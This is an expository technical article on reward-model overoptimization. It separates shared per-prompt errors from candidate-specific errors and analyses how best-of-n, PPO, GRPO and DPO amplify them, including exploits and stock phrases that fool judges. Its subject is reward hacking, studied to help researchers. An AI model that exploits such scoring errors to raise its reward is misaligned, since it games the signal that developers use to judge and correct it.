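# Shared and candidate-specific errors in reward models, and which of them drive overoptimization

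## Reward models and overoptimization

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number, the score. Developers use these scores to steer language models toward answers that people like. The reward model stands in for human judges because nobody has a formula for a helpful reply or a good summary, and paying people to judge every answer in a training run would cost too much. Its score only estimates the answer's actual quality, or true reward. If developers push a language model hard enough toward high scores, the scores can keep rising while true reward levels off or falls. Researchers call this overoptimization.

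### Learning scores from pairs of answers

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, then train the result on human comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking was then split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, which gives 36 pairs for nine answers. The labels are noisy, as contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

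To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the person's choice. The difference between two scores therefore predicts log odds. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes the difference this way for reward models trained on summaries of Reddit posts.

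The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to both leaves it unchanged, so the comparisons don't determine where zero lies. The InstructGPT team set the zero by shifting all scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. That single shift can't correct errors that vary from prompt to prompt. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, a reward model could score every answer to one prompt ten points too high and every answer to another ten points too low without changing the training loss.

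### Two ways to optimize against a score

Best-of-n sampling does not change the language model. For each prompt, the language model generates n candidates, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Raising n is the only way to optimize more strongly for the reward model's score.

To compare amounts of pushing, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. Take an answer from the optimized model, divide its probability there by its probability under the starting model, take the logarithm, and average over many answers. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is

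KL = log n − (n−1)/n

and it follows from a short calculation. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers that score below a given answer. For one random draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1; for the best of n draws it has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives the formula. The score's size never comes in, only the ranking. In the table that Stiennon and colleagues compiled, 8 candidates cost 1.2 nats, 64 cost 3.2 and 512 cost 5.2, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many candidates.

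Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to the true value for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice among the n samples.

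Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (in most of this work proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the starting model. Training then maximizes the average of

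r(x, y) − η·log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where η sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution, which real training only approximates, is π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/η): every answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A small η lets a modest lead in score outweigh a large deficit in original probability. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

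### The founding experiment

The same team had early evidence that the second worry was justified. They trained several summarizers against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but labelers liked them less as optimization increased, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

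Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook on learning from human feedback. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones by the same metric, while an overoptimized model has become better at earning the score, but the metric itself is flawed.

Mapping the rise and fall in detail takes far more labels than most teams can buy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a second reward model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. Then they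 optimized a language model against one of the small reward models, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

The gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and gain R measured from the starting model, two simple curves fitted the results:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α controls the initial gain and β the loss that eventually overtakes it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β, with a gain of α²/4β, and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues found both curves empirically, by trying out different shapes. The reinforcement learning curve cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n curve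 is better supported, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Those figures are averages over many prompts, and scores for a single prompt change much less smoothly. One prompt was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? The best of 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model rated 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model, which this experiment treats as the truth, therefore makes errors too.

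Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, the same α fit all sizes and only β fell as size increased, so the gold score climbed at much the same rate early on but peaked later and higher with a larger reward model. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced its later decline, though the coefficients did not follow a clear scaling law. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much new data helped, but training on the same data four times did not.

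Some of the other results were less expected. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was no better than without the penalty. The team warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings.

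People's labels can differ from what people want, and this design cannot measure that difference because it treats a model's score as the truth.

### What later work confirmed and changed

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. They also ran a version in which they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With a single reward model and these noisy labels, a strong enough KL penalty stopped the decline but considerably reduced final quality. This is roughly what we would expect if the penalty mostly amounts to stopping early.

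Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and its relatives degrade in a similar way at high KL divergence. The same survey reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. If their reinforcement learning curve holds in every round, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final gain, so each extra round adds less than the one before.

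On the amount of data there is now a candidate law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modeled the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and proved that no method can gain more than

σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons, and p the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. One ceiling comes from how far the model may move and the other from how much the comparisons reveal, so the KL allowance should grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the data. They then reran the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed √log M closely (R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, against 0.571 for a straight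 line in M). Plain log M fitted that case almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. They also added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, and the law may look different for someone who collects more comparisons on the same prompts.

Reward-model size also matters for generative reward models, a newer design that writes out a verdict on two answers instead of giving a number. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used such judges to train story-writing models with an online form of DPO, taking a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. Larger judges produced better policies (the models being trained), even when the judge was already larger than the policy. Policy size seemed to affect overoptimization more than it had in the 2022 work. Under judges that reasoned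 before answering, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end of the run. This does not strictly contradict the 2022 finding, which measured optimization by KL divergence rather than training steps.

The reasoning judges agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed test set, but judges that answered immediately trained the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. A different judge, given a sample of the stories, preferred those from writers trained by the immediate-answer judges only 42 times out of 80, so the ranking may not hold under a different gold standard. But other work has also found a gap between test accuracy and usefulness in training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues,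 2025) found that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the models trained using those reward models.

### Which errors turn the curve down

Overoptimization may depend on the kind of errors a reward model makes, not just how many. Gao and colleagues showed that when true reward and the error are independent and both follow normal distributions, true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. They suspected, but did not test, that when true reward does fall, the cause is mostly answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Some errors do not harm selection. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a score that is off by the same constant everywhere still ranks answers perfectly. According to Lambert, which types of error in the training process lead to overoptimization is an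 open research question.

Suppose a basketball coach wants the tallest of ten children and measures them against a wall chart hung three centimeters too low. Every reading is three centimeters too high, so the coach still picks the right child. This shared error would cause trouble only if the coach compared these readings with some from another wall. Now suppose the chart is hung correctly but the children keep their shoes on. Some soles are thicker than others, so each reading has its own idiosyncratic error. The child with the highest reading now tends to be both tall and wearing thick soles, and the more children the coach measures, the thicker the winner's soles are likely to be (a case of what economists call the winner's curse). If the coach holds the contest every week, the children will learn to wear thicker soles, and the readings will rise even though no one has grown.

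Small errors in individual answers' scores may only make the selected answer slightly worse than its score suggests. A very large error can get an answer selected almost regardless of its quality. What kind of scoring error makes true reward start to fall, rather than just rise more slowly? Is it the same kind when someone picks among the answers to one prompt as when a model trains on scores from thousands of prompts?

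## Which errors cancel within a prompt

Write t(x, y) for the true reward of answer y to prompt x. The score r(x, y) usually misses it by some amount, and this error has two parts:

r(x, y) = t(x, y) + b(x) + e(x, y)

The shared error b(x) is the average error over a specified language model's answers to prompt x. The idiosyncratic error e(x, y) is the rest of the error on answer y, so it averages zero over that model's answers. If the coach's chart is too low and the children are also wearing shoes, b is three centimeters plus the average sole thickness, and e is the difference between each child's sole thickness and that average.

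The shared error cannot affect methods that depend only on differences between scores for the same prompt. These include best-of-n and most reinforcement learning, but not every use of a reward model.

### The split depends on which model writes the candidates

Suppose a reward model gives two undeserved points to any answer with bullet points. If a language model always answers a certain prompt in bullet points, the shared error b is 2 and the candidate-specific error e is zero. If it does so half the time, b is 1 and e is either +1 or −1. If it never does, both are zero. The reward model is the same in all three cases, so how much of its error is shared depends on the language model that wrote the answers. Reinforcement learning keeps changing that language model, so the split changes too.

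The difference between the errors of two answers does not depend on how the error is split into b(x) and e(x, y). Switching to another language model changes b(x) by some amount and e(x, y) by the opposite amount for every answer, so e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂) stays the same.

Average scores also depend on which model generated the answers. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found this in *Poolwise* when they tried to remove prompt effects from real scores. They took answers to 378 prompts, subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve reference answers to the same prompt, and kept the top 30% of all the answers. Two small language models had written six references each. Using only one model's six references changed 9 to 25% of the selection, while using six references drawn equally from both models changed only 3 to 6%. Which models wrote the references therefore mattered more than the number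 of references.

### Four things that b(x) leaves unchanged

In best-of-n, the gap between the scores of any two candidates is

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = [t(x, y₁) − t(x, y₂)] + [e(x, y₁) − e(x, y₂)]

and b(x), which was in both scores, has gone. Every comparison comes out the same with or without it, so the same candidate wins, however large b(x) is and however many candidates there are.

Accurately scoring how good a prompt's answers tend to be doesn't help best-of-n either. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the example of four candidates with true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the expected quality is about 0.74, even if the judge's scores correctly reflect which prompts tend to get good answers.

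The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through the same difference, so adding b(x) to every score doesn't change it. The loss is also unchanged for longer rankings under the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The probability of choosing an answer next is exp(r) for that answer divided by the sum of exp(r) over the answers still available. Adding b(x) multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(b(x)), so the factor cancels.

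For the optimal KL-penalized policy, write s(x, y) = t(x, y) + e(x, y) for the score without its shared error. The earlier formula, π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/η), left out the normalizer, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. With it, and with the exponential split into two factors, the formula is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(s(x, y)/η)·exp(b(x)/η) / Σ π₀(y′|x)·exp(s(x, y′)/η)·exp(b(x)/η)

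where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The factor exp(b(x)/η) is the same for every y′, so it comes out of the sum and cancels with the one on top. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, prove this and the ranking result for any two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt.

Actual training approaches the optimum in small steps, each of which follows an estimate of the policy gradient. This is the direction in which to change the language model's parameters so that the average score rises fastest. For one prompt it equals the average, over the model's answers, of r(x, y)·∇log π(y|x). The shared error contributes

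b(x)·Σ π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = b(x)·Σ ∇π(y|x) = b(x)·∇Σ π(y|x) = b(x)·∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities add up to one. The idiosyncratic error can't be factored out of the sum this way because it differs from answer to answer. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) states more generally that a term drops out of the expected gradient if, given the prompt, it is independent of the sampled answer.

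### Noise in the gradient, and how subtracting a mean removes it

The last result holds only on average. Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled answers, and b(x) can make the estimate much noisier.

Suppose a model has one adjustable parameter and currently gives each of two answers half the time. Raising the parameter makes the second answer more likely, and ∇log π is −½ for the first answer and +½ for the second. If their scores are 1 and 2, the gradient estimate from a single sample (score times ∇log π) is either −0.5 or +1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.75. A shared error of 4 raises the scores to 5 and 6 and changes the estimates to −2.5 and +3. The mean is still 0.25, but the standard deviation is 2.75, so estimating the gradient with the same precision takes about 13 times as many samples.

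Developers remedy this by subtracting a baseline, a single number, from every score for the prompt. Subtracting it doesn't change the expected gradient, by the argument above. *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (2025) derives the baseline that minimizes the gradient's variance, which *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) describes as a weighted average of the rewards. In the example, this baseline is 5.5, the plain average of the two scores, and both samples then give a gradient of exactly 0.25. PPO instead subtracts a learned prediction of the score, which removes as much of b(x) as the predictor has learned.

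Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a common alternative to PPO, needs no predictor. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses their mean score as the baseline. With bars for group means, the group-relative advantage of answer i before any division is

rᵢ − r̄ = (tᵢ − t̄) + (eᵢ − ē)

Here b(x) cancels in every sample, not just on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't reintroduce it, since adding a constant to every score leaves their spread unchanged. Although the group mean includes the answer's own score, which breaks the independence condition, rᵢ − r̄ is exactly (G − 1)/G times the difference between rᵢ and the mean score of the other answers, where G is the group size. As *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) points out, including the answer's own score therefore only scales the update by a constant factor (7/8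 for groups of eight), which amounts to a slightly smaller learning rate.

### Pairwise training cannot find the offsets

Since b(x) doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss, within-prompt comparisons can't correct it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem, in which several reward functions would produce exactly the same data, so even unlimited data can't distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if all of those reward functions lead to the same result in use. Within-prompt comparisons leave one unknown offset per prompt, which is harmless for best-of-n but not for a task that compares scores across prompts.

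A network trained on pairs still gives each prompt some offset, which depends on the network's initial weights and on whatever it picked up while learning the differences between answers. DPO fixes the offsets by convention. It uses η·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the score, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all reward functions that differ only by prompt offsets, exactly one has this form. For that function, exp(r/η) averages one over the starting model's answers to each prompt. So if every answer to a prompt became two points better, these scores would not change.

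Other kinds of data do determine the offsets, such as ratings of each answer on a scale, which the reward model is trained to predict. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error for one prompt's answers into the variance of the errors around their mean and the squared gap between the mean score and the mean rating. The second term penalizes a wrong offset. They trained otherwise identical models with and without this term, then used each to select the highest-scoring 30% of answers to 1,123 new prompts. At 1.7 billion parameters, the answers selected by the model trained with the term had human ratings 0.118 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4. The model trained without it was slightly better at ordering two answers to the same prompt (76.1% against 75.3%), so a benchmark that compares answers only within prompts would have ranked the worse model for this task higher.

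People could also compare answers to different prompts. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that restricting comparisons to a single prompt has no inherent advantage. A comparison between an answer to prompt A and an answer to prompt B depends on b(A) − b(B), so enough of these comparisons would determine every offset up to a constant shared by all prompts. However, it's less clear what people mean when they prefer an answer to one prompt over an answer to another, such as a good limerick over a good explanation of a tax form.

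### Where the shared error does harm

In this example, the reward model overrates every answer to prompt A by four points and makes no error on prompt B.

| Candidate | True reward | Shared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| A2 | 2 | +4 | 6 |
| A3 | 3 | +4 | 7 |
| B1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B3 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Best-of-3 picks A3 and B3, the best answer to each prompt. But a developer choosing training data might want the best three of all six answers. The three highest-scoring answers are A3, A2 and B3, whose mean true reward is (3 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3.67. The best three all come from prompt B and average 5. Picking three at random would give 3.5 on average, so picking by score is only slightly better than chance, even though the scores rank the answers to each prompt perfectly.

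One repair is to subtract each prompt's mean score, which gives both prompts scores of −1, 0 and 1. A3 and B3 are then kept, A2 and B2 tie for third place, and the expected mean true reward is 4.17. This is better than 3.67 but short of 5, because the subtraction also removes the real difference between the prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted reference means in this way with real reward models, the average rating of the selected answers fell for all six of their main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The raw prompt levels, even with their errors, carried useful information about which prompts had good answers.

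A fixed threshold has the same weakness as pooled selection. A developer who accepts every answer that scores at least 6 will accept two poor answers to prompt A and reject two better answers to prompt B. The same researchers set thresholds that kept 30% of the answers in one half of their data. Those thresholds kept 26 to 35% of the answers in the other half, but on a related dataset they kept 46 to 60% for five of the six reward models. Some of that increase may reflect better answers rather than error.

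Rules for when to stop sampling often use a threshold too. Suppose a system generates answers until one scores at least 5. On prompt A it always stops after the first answer, even if that is A1, the worst of the six. On prompt B it rejects B1 and generates another answer, even though B1 is better than every answer to prompt A. A rule that stops when the best score stops improving avoids this problem, because it uses only differences between scores on the same prompt.

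Reported average scores can also mislead. Prompt A averages 6 and prompt B averages 5, but their true averages are 2 and 5. Comparing two language models on the same prompts removes any offset that applies to both models' answers, but each model can still have its own b(x). If one model always writes in bullet points and the other never does, the reward model that overrates bullet points makes no idiosyncratic error on either model's answers, but it still gives the first model a two-point advantage on every prompt.

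A training method can also depend on the absolute level of a prompt's scores, so that a shared error no longer cancels. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object that GRPO rewards a wrong answer for being less bad than the rest of its group. Their baseline is either the group mean or a fixed score for minimum correctness, whichever is higher. Suppose the minimum is 0 and three wrong answers should score −3, −2 and −1. The baseline is 0, so all three advantages are negative, as intended. With a shared error of +4, the scores become 1, 2 and 3, the baseline becomes their mean of 2, and the least bad answer gets an advantage of +1. The method therefore protects against rewarding wrong answers only to the extent that the absolute level of the scores is reliable.

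Shared errors also fail to cancel when scores go through a nonlinear transformation. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) wanted training to put less weight on improving answers that are already good. They passed scores through the function log σ(r), where σ(r) = 1/(1 + exp(−r)), which flattens out at high scores. Scores of 1 and 2 come out 0.19 apart, but after a shared error of +4 the gap is only 0.004, and training would hardly distinguish the two answers. So they first subtract the score of a reference answer, such as a stock refusal when training for harmlessness, which cancels b(x) before the transformation. But the reward model may score the refusal wrongly, and that error becomes a new shared error, shifting every candidate's score for the prompt before the transformation.

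### Errors of scale

A reward model can also exaggerate or understate the differences between a prompt's answers. Suppose the score is a(x)·t(x, y), with a(x) positive. The order of the answers is still right, so best-of-n still picks the best one, but the error, (a(x) − 1)·t(x, y), differs between answers. Its average over the prompt's answers is b(x). The rest is the idiosyncratic error e(x, y), which is (a(x) − 1) times the amount by which the answer's true reward exceeds the prompt's average. If the true rewards are 4, 5 and 6 and the reward model doubles them, b is 5 and the idiosyncratic errors are −1, 0 and +1.

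Scale errors cancel only in part. Doubling all scores turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead and raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%. This changes the Bradley–Terry loss, so preference data can in principle correct the mistake. In the optimal policy, multiplying the scores by a(x) is equivalent to dividing η by a(x), so the language model moves further from its starting point on prompts where the reward model exaggerates score differences. The policy gradient for the prompt is also multiplied by a(x).

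Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes a(x). *ViRA* (2026) notes that using a single divisor for a whole batch of prompts does not, because it preserves the ratios between prompts. But dividing by each group's own standard deviation can also magnify irrelevant differences. If one of four equally good answers loses a tiny amount of score for an irrelevant reason, its advantage after the division is −1.73 and the others get +0.58, however tiny the loss. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes this happening to AI agents in training. When all attempts at a task failed, the main difference left between them was a small bonus for predicting the next observation, and the division scaled this difference up to full-sized advantages.

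The division also fails to repair a scale error caused by random mistakes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, study graders that mark answers right (1) or wrong (0) and sometimes slip. If the grader passes a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and fails a share ρ₋ of right ones, the average mark for an answer is

ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·t

With ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0.1, wrong answers average 0.2 and right ones 0.9. The 0.2 is a shift shared by all answers, so it cancels. But the gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't restore it, because the random mistakes keep the standard deviation large. If half the answers are right, the gap falls from 2 standard deviations to 1.4. The team proved that, under their model of training, accuracy then settles at a lower value than with a perfect grader.

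### Three meanings of "shared"

So far, "shared" has meant shared by the answers to one prompt, like the four extra points on prompt A. Researchers also use the word for errors that recur across prompts and for errors that several evaluators make, but these don't necessarily cancel within a prompt.

El Mansouri and colleagues mention that language models acting as judges sometimes accept a wrong solution because it contains a phrase like "Let's solve this step by step." This error may recur across thousands of math problems, but on any one problem it helps only the candidates that contain the phrase, so it is idiosyncratic within the prompt. It would be a shared error b(x) only if every candidate contained the phrase.

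*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports an error shared by all the language models it tested as raters of classroom transcripts. This error was large compared with what rewording the instructions was likely to correct, though according to the paper, part of it may lie in the human scores used as the standard. Such an error can be harmless for best-of-n if every evaluator overrates all the answers to a prompt equally, but it does harm when the evaluators all overrate the same candidate.

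An error can be shared in both of these senses and still determine which candidate wins within a prompt. Suppose two judges each give two undeserved points to any answer that contains the stock phrase. A prompt has two candidates, a plain one with a true reward of 3 and one with the phrase and a true reward of 2. Both judges score them 3 and 4, so averaging the judges doesn't change the scores, and the worse answer wins. Half of the two-point error is shared between the candidates (b = 1) and cancels. The other half is idiosyncratic (e = −1 for the plain answer and +1 for the other), and it reverses the order on every prompt with such a pair.

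## How selection magnifies candidate-level errors: the probability theory

The shared error cancels in best-of-n, so only true reward t and idiosyncratic error e decide which candidate wins. The error e averages zero over all answers to a prompt but more than zero over the winners, so the winner is usually worse than its score suggests. Whether the winner's true reward also falls as n grows depends on the shape of the error distribution.

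### When true reward and error are both normal

Suppose true reward t and error e are independent and normally distributed across a prompt's candidates, with standard deviations σₜ and σₑ. Both are measured from their means for that prompt. The scores r = t + e then have standard deviation s = √(σₜ² + σₑ²), and their reliability is λ = σₜ²/s².

Each score is s times a standard normal variable, so the highest of n scores averages s·m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normals (1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64). To find how much of this is real, consider t − λr. Its covariance with the score is σₜ² − λs², which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so t − λr averages zero at every score. Candidates with score r therefore have a mean true reward of λr, and since best-of-n looks only at scores, this holds for the winner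 too:

winner's true reward = λ·s·m(n)

winner's error = (1 − λ)·s·m(n)

With both standard deviations equal to 1, λ is one half. The winner's true reward is about 0.73 at n = 4, 1.25 at n = 16 and 1.66 at n = 64, and its score is twice its true reward in each case. The overestimate grows with n (the winner's curse, which the next section traces to auctions), but true reward never falls. Because of the errors, reaching a true reward of 1.66 takes 64 candidates, while a perfect reward model would need about 13.

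For large n, m(n) grows roughly as √(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1. In the normal case, true reward is therefore approximately linear in d, the square root of the KL divergence. This matches the rising part, α·d, of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-n results, but it doesn't explain the falling part, −β·d².

If true reward and error are jointly normal, correlation between them can't make true reward rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows. It only changes the slope from λ to (σₜ² + Cov(t, e))/s². If the covariance is below −σₜ², the slope is negative and true reward falls from the second candidate on. Otherwise, it never falls. For true reward to rise and then fall, the highest scores must relate to it differently from the middling ones.

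### True reward at each score quantile

A more general formula makes this precise. Let u be the share of the starting model's answers to the prompt that score below a given answer, and let Q(u) be the mean true reward of answers at that quantile. A candidate at quantile u beats all n − 1 others with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the same density that gave the KL formula. Averaging Q over it gives the expected true reward of best-of-n, assuming no ties:

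V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

In the normal case, Q(u) is λ·s times the standard normal quantile of u. It increases over the whole range of u, and the integral is again λ·s·m(n).

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, treat this identity as standard and derive from it what one more candidate is worth:

V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

An extra candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner. The chance that the current winner lies below quantile u and the newcomer above it is uⁿ(1 − u), and the gain from switching is the increase in Q from the old winner's quantile to the newcomer's. If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V has at most one peak, so the first n at which another candidate doesn't help is the best n. More generally, Gui and colleagues prove that V can't have more turning points than Q, though it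 can have fewer.

As n grows, the integral depends increasingly on the top of Q. The winner comes from the top 1% of scores about 4% of the time with 4 candidates and 47% of the time with 64. A defect that affects only the top 0.1% of scores can change the winner in at most 1.6% of trials with 16 candidates, but in up to 63% with 1,000. A best-of-n curve that is still rising at n = 16 is therefore weak evidence about how it behaves at n = 1,000.

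### A rare exploit

Take the normal case with both standard deviations equal to 1, and replace 2% of the candidates with exploits that have a true reward of −2 and a score of 6. Only about one ordinary candidate in 100,000 scores above 6, so an exploit wins almost whenever one turns up. The chance that none does is 0.98ⁿ, so

V(n) ≈ 0.98ⁿ·m(n)/√2 − 2·(1 − 0.98ⁿ)

| n | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's mean score | Winner's mean true reward | True reward without exploits |
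|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 1.81 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 15% | 2.61 | 0.56 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 28% | 3.46 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 48% | 4.39 | −0.19 | 1.46 |
| 64 | 73% | 5.26 | −1.00 | 1.66 |

True reward peaks at about 0.57 with 7 candidates and is almost the same with 8. By 32 candidates, best-of-n does worse than picking an answer at random, although the mean score is still rising. In terms of the identity, Q rises until quantile 0.98 and then drops to −2.

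A test on random pairs of answers would hardly reveal the problem. Exploits reduce the share of pairs that the scores order correctly from 75% to only 72%, because few pairs contain an exploit.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so an exploit that scored 60 would do no more damage than one that scores 6. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also uses the size of the scores, because its optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/η). With η = 1, exploits make up 75% of the optimized model's answers if they score 6 and 29% if they score 4. A very large error is therefore more dangerous under a KL penalty than under best-of-n with a moderate n.

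### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example, the exploits were bad answers with large errors. True reward can also stop rising when the errors are independent of quality, if large errors are common enough.

Suppose half the answers to a math problem are right (true reward 1) and half are wrong (true reward 0). To get the same score, a wrong answer needs one more point of error than a right one. How strongly a high score favors the right answer depends on how much rarer that extra point of error is:

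- With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the odds that an answer is right are 12 to 1 at a score of 3 and 90 to 1 at a score of 5. They keep growing.
- With Laplace errors, the density falls by a constant factor for each extra point. If that factor is e (about 2.7), the odds are 2.7 to 1 at every score above 1. Best-of-n then never gets more than 73% of problems right, however large n is.
- With errors whose density falls off as 1/x⁴, the odds are 5 to 1 at a score of 3 but only 1.04 to 1 at a score of 100. An extremely high score is hardly evidence of anything except a large error.

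Gui and colleagues prove the general version for bounded true rewards and independent errors. As the number of candidates n grows, expected true reward approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, a plateau if they are Laplace, and the starting model's average if they are heavy-tailed. So if the errors are heavy-tailed and selecting among some number of candidates gives a higher expected true reward than a random pick, expected true reward must peak at a finite n.

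That peak may lie beyond any n a developer would use. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues drew errors from Student's t-distribution, whose tails get heavier as its degrees of freedom fall. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true reward clearly began to fall. With 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the same theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average.

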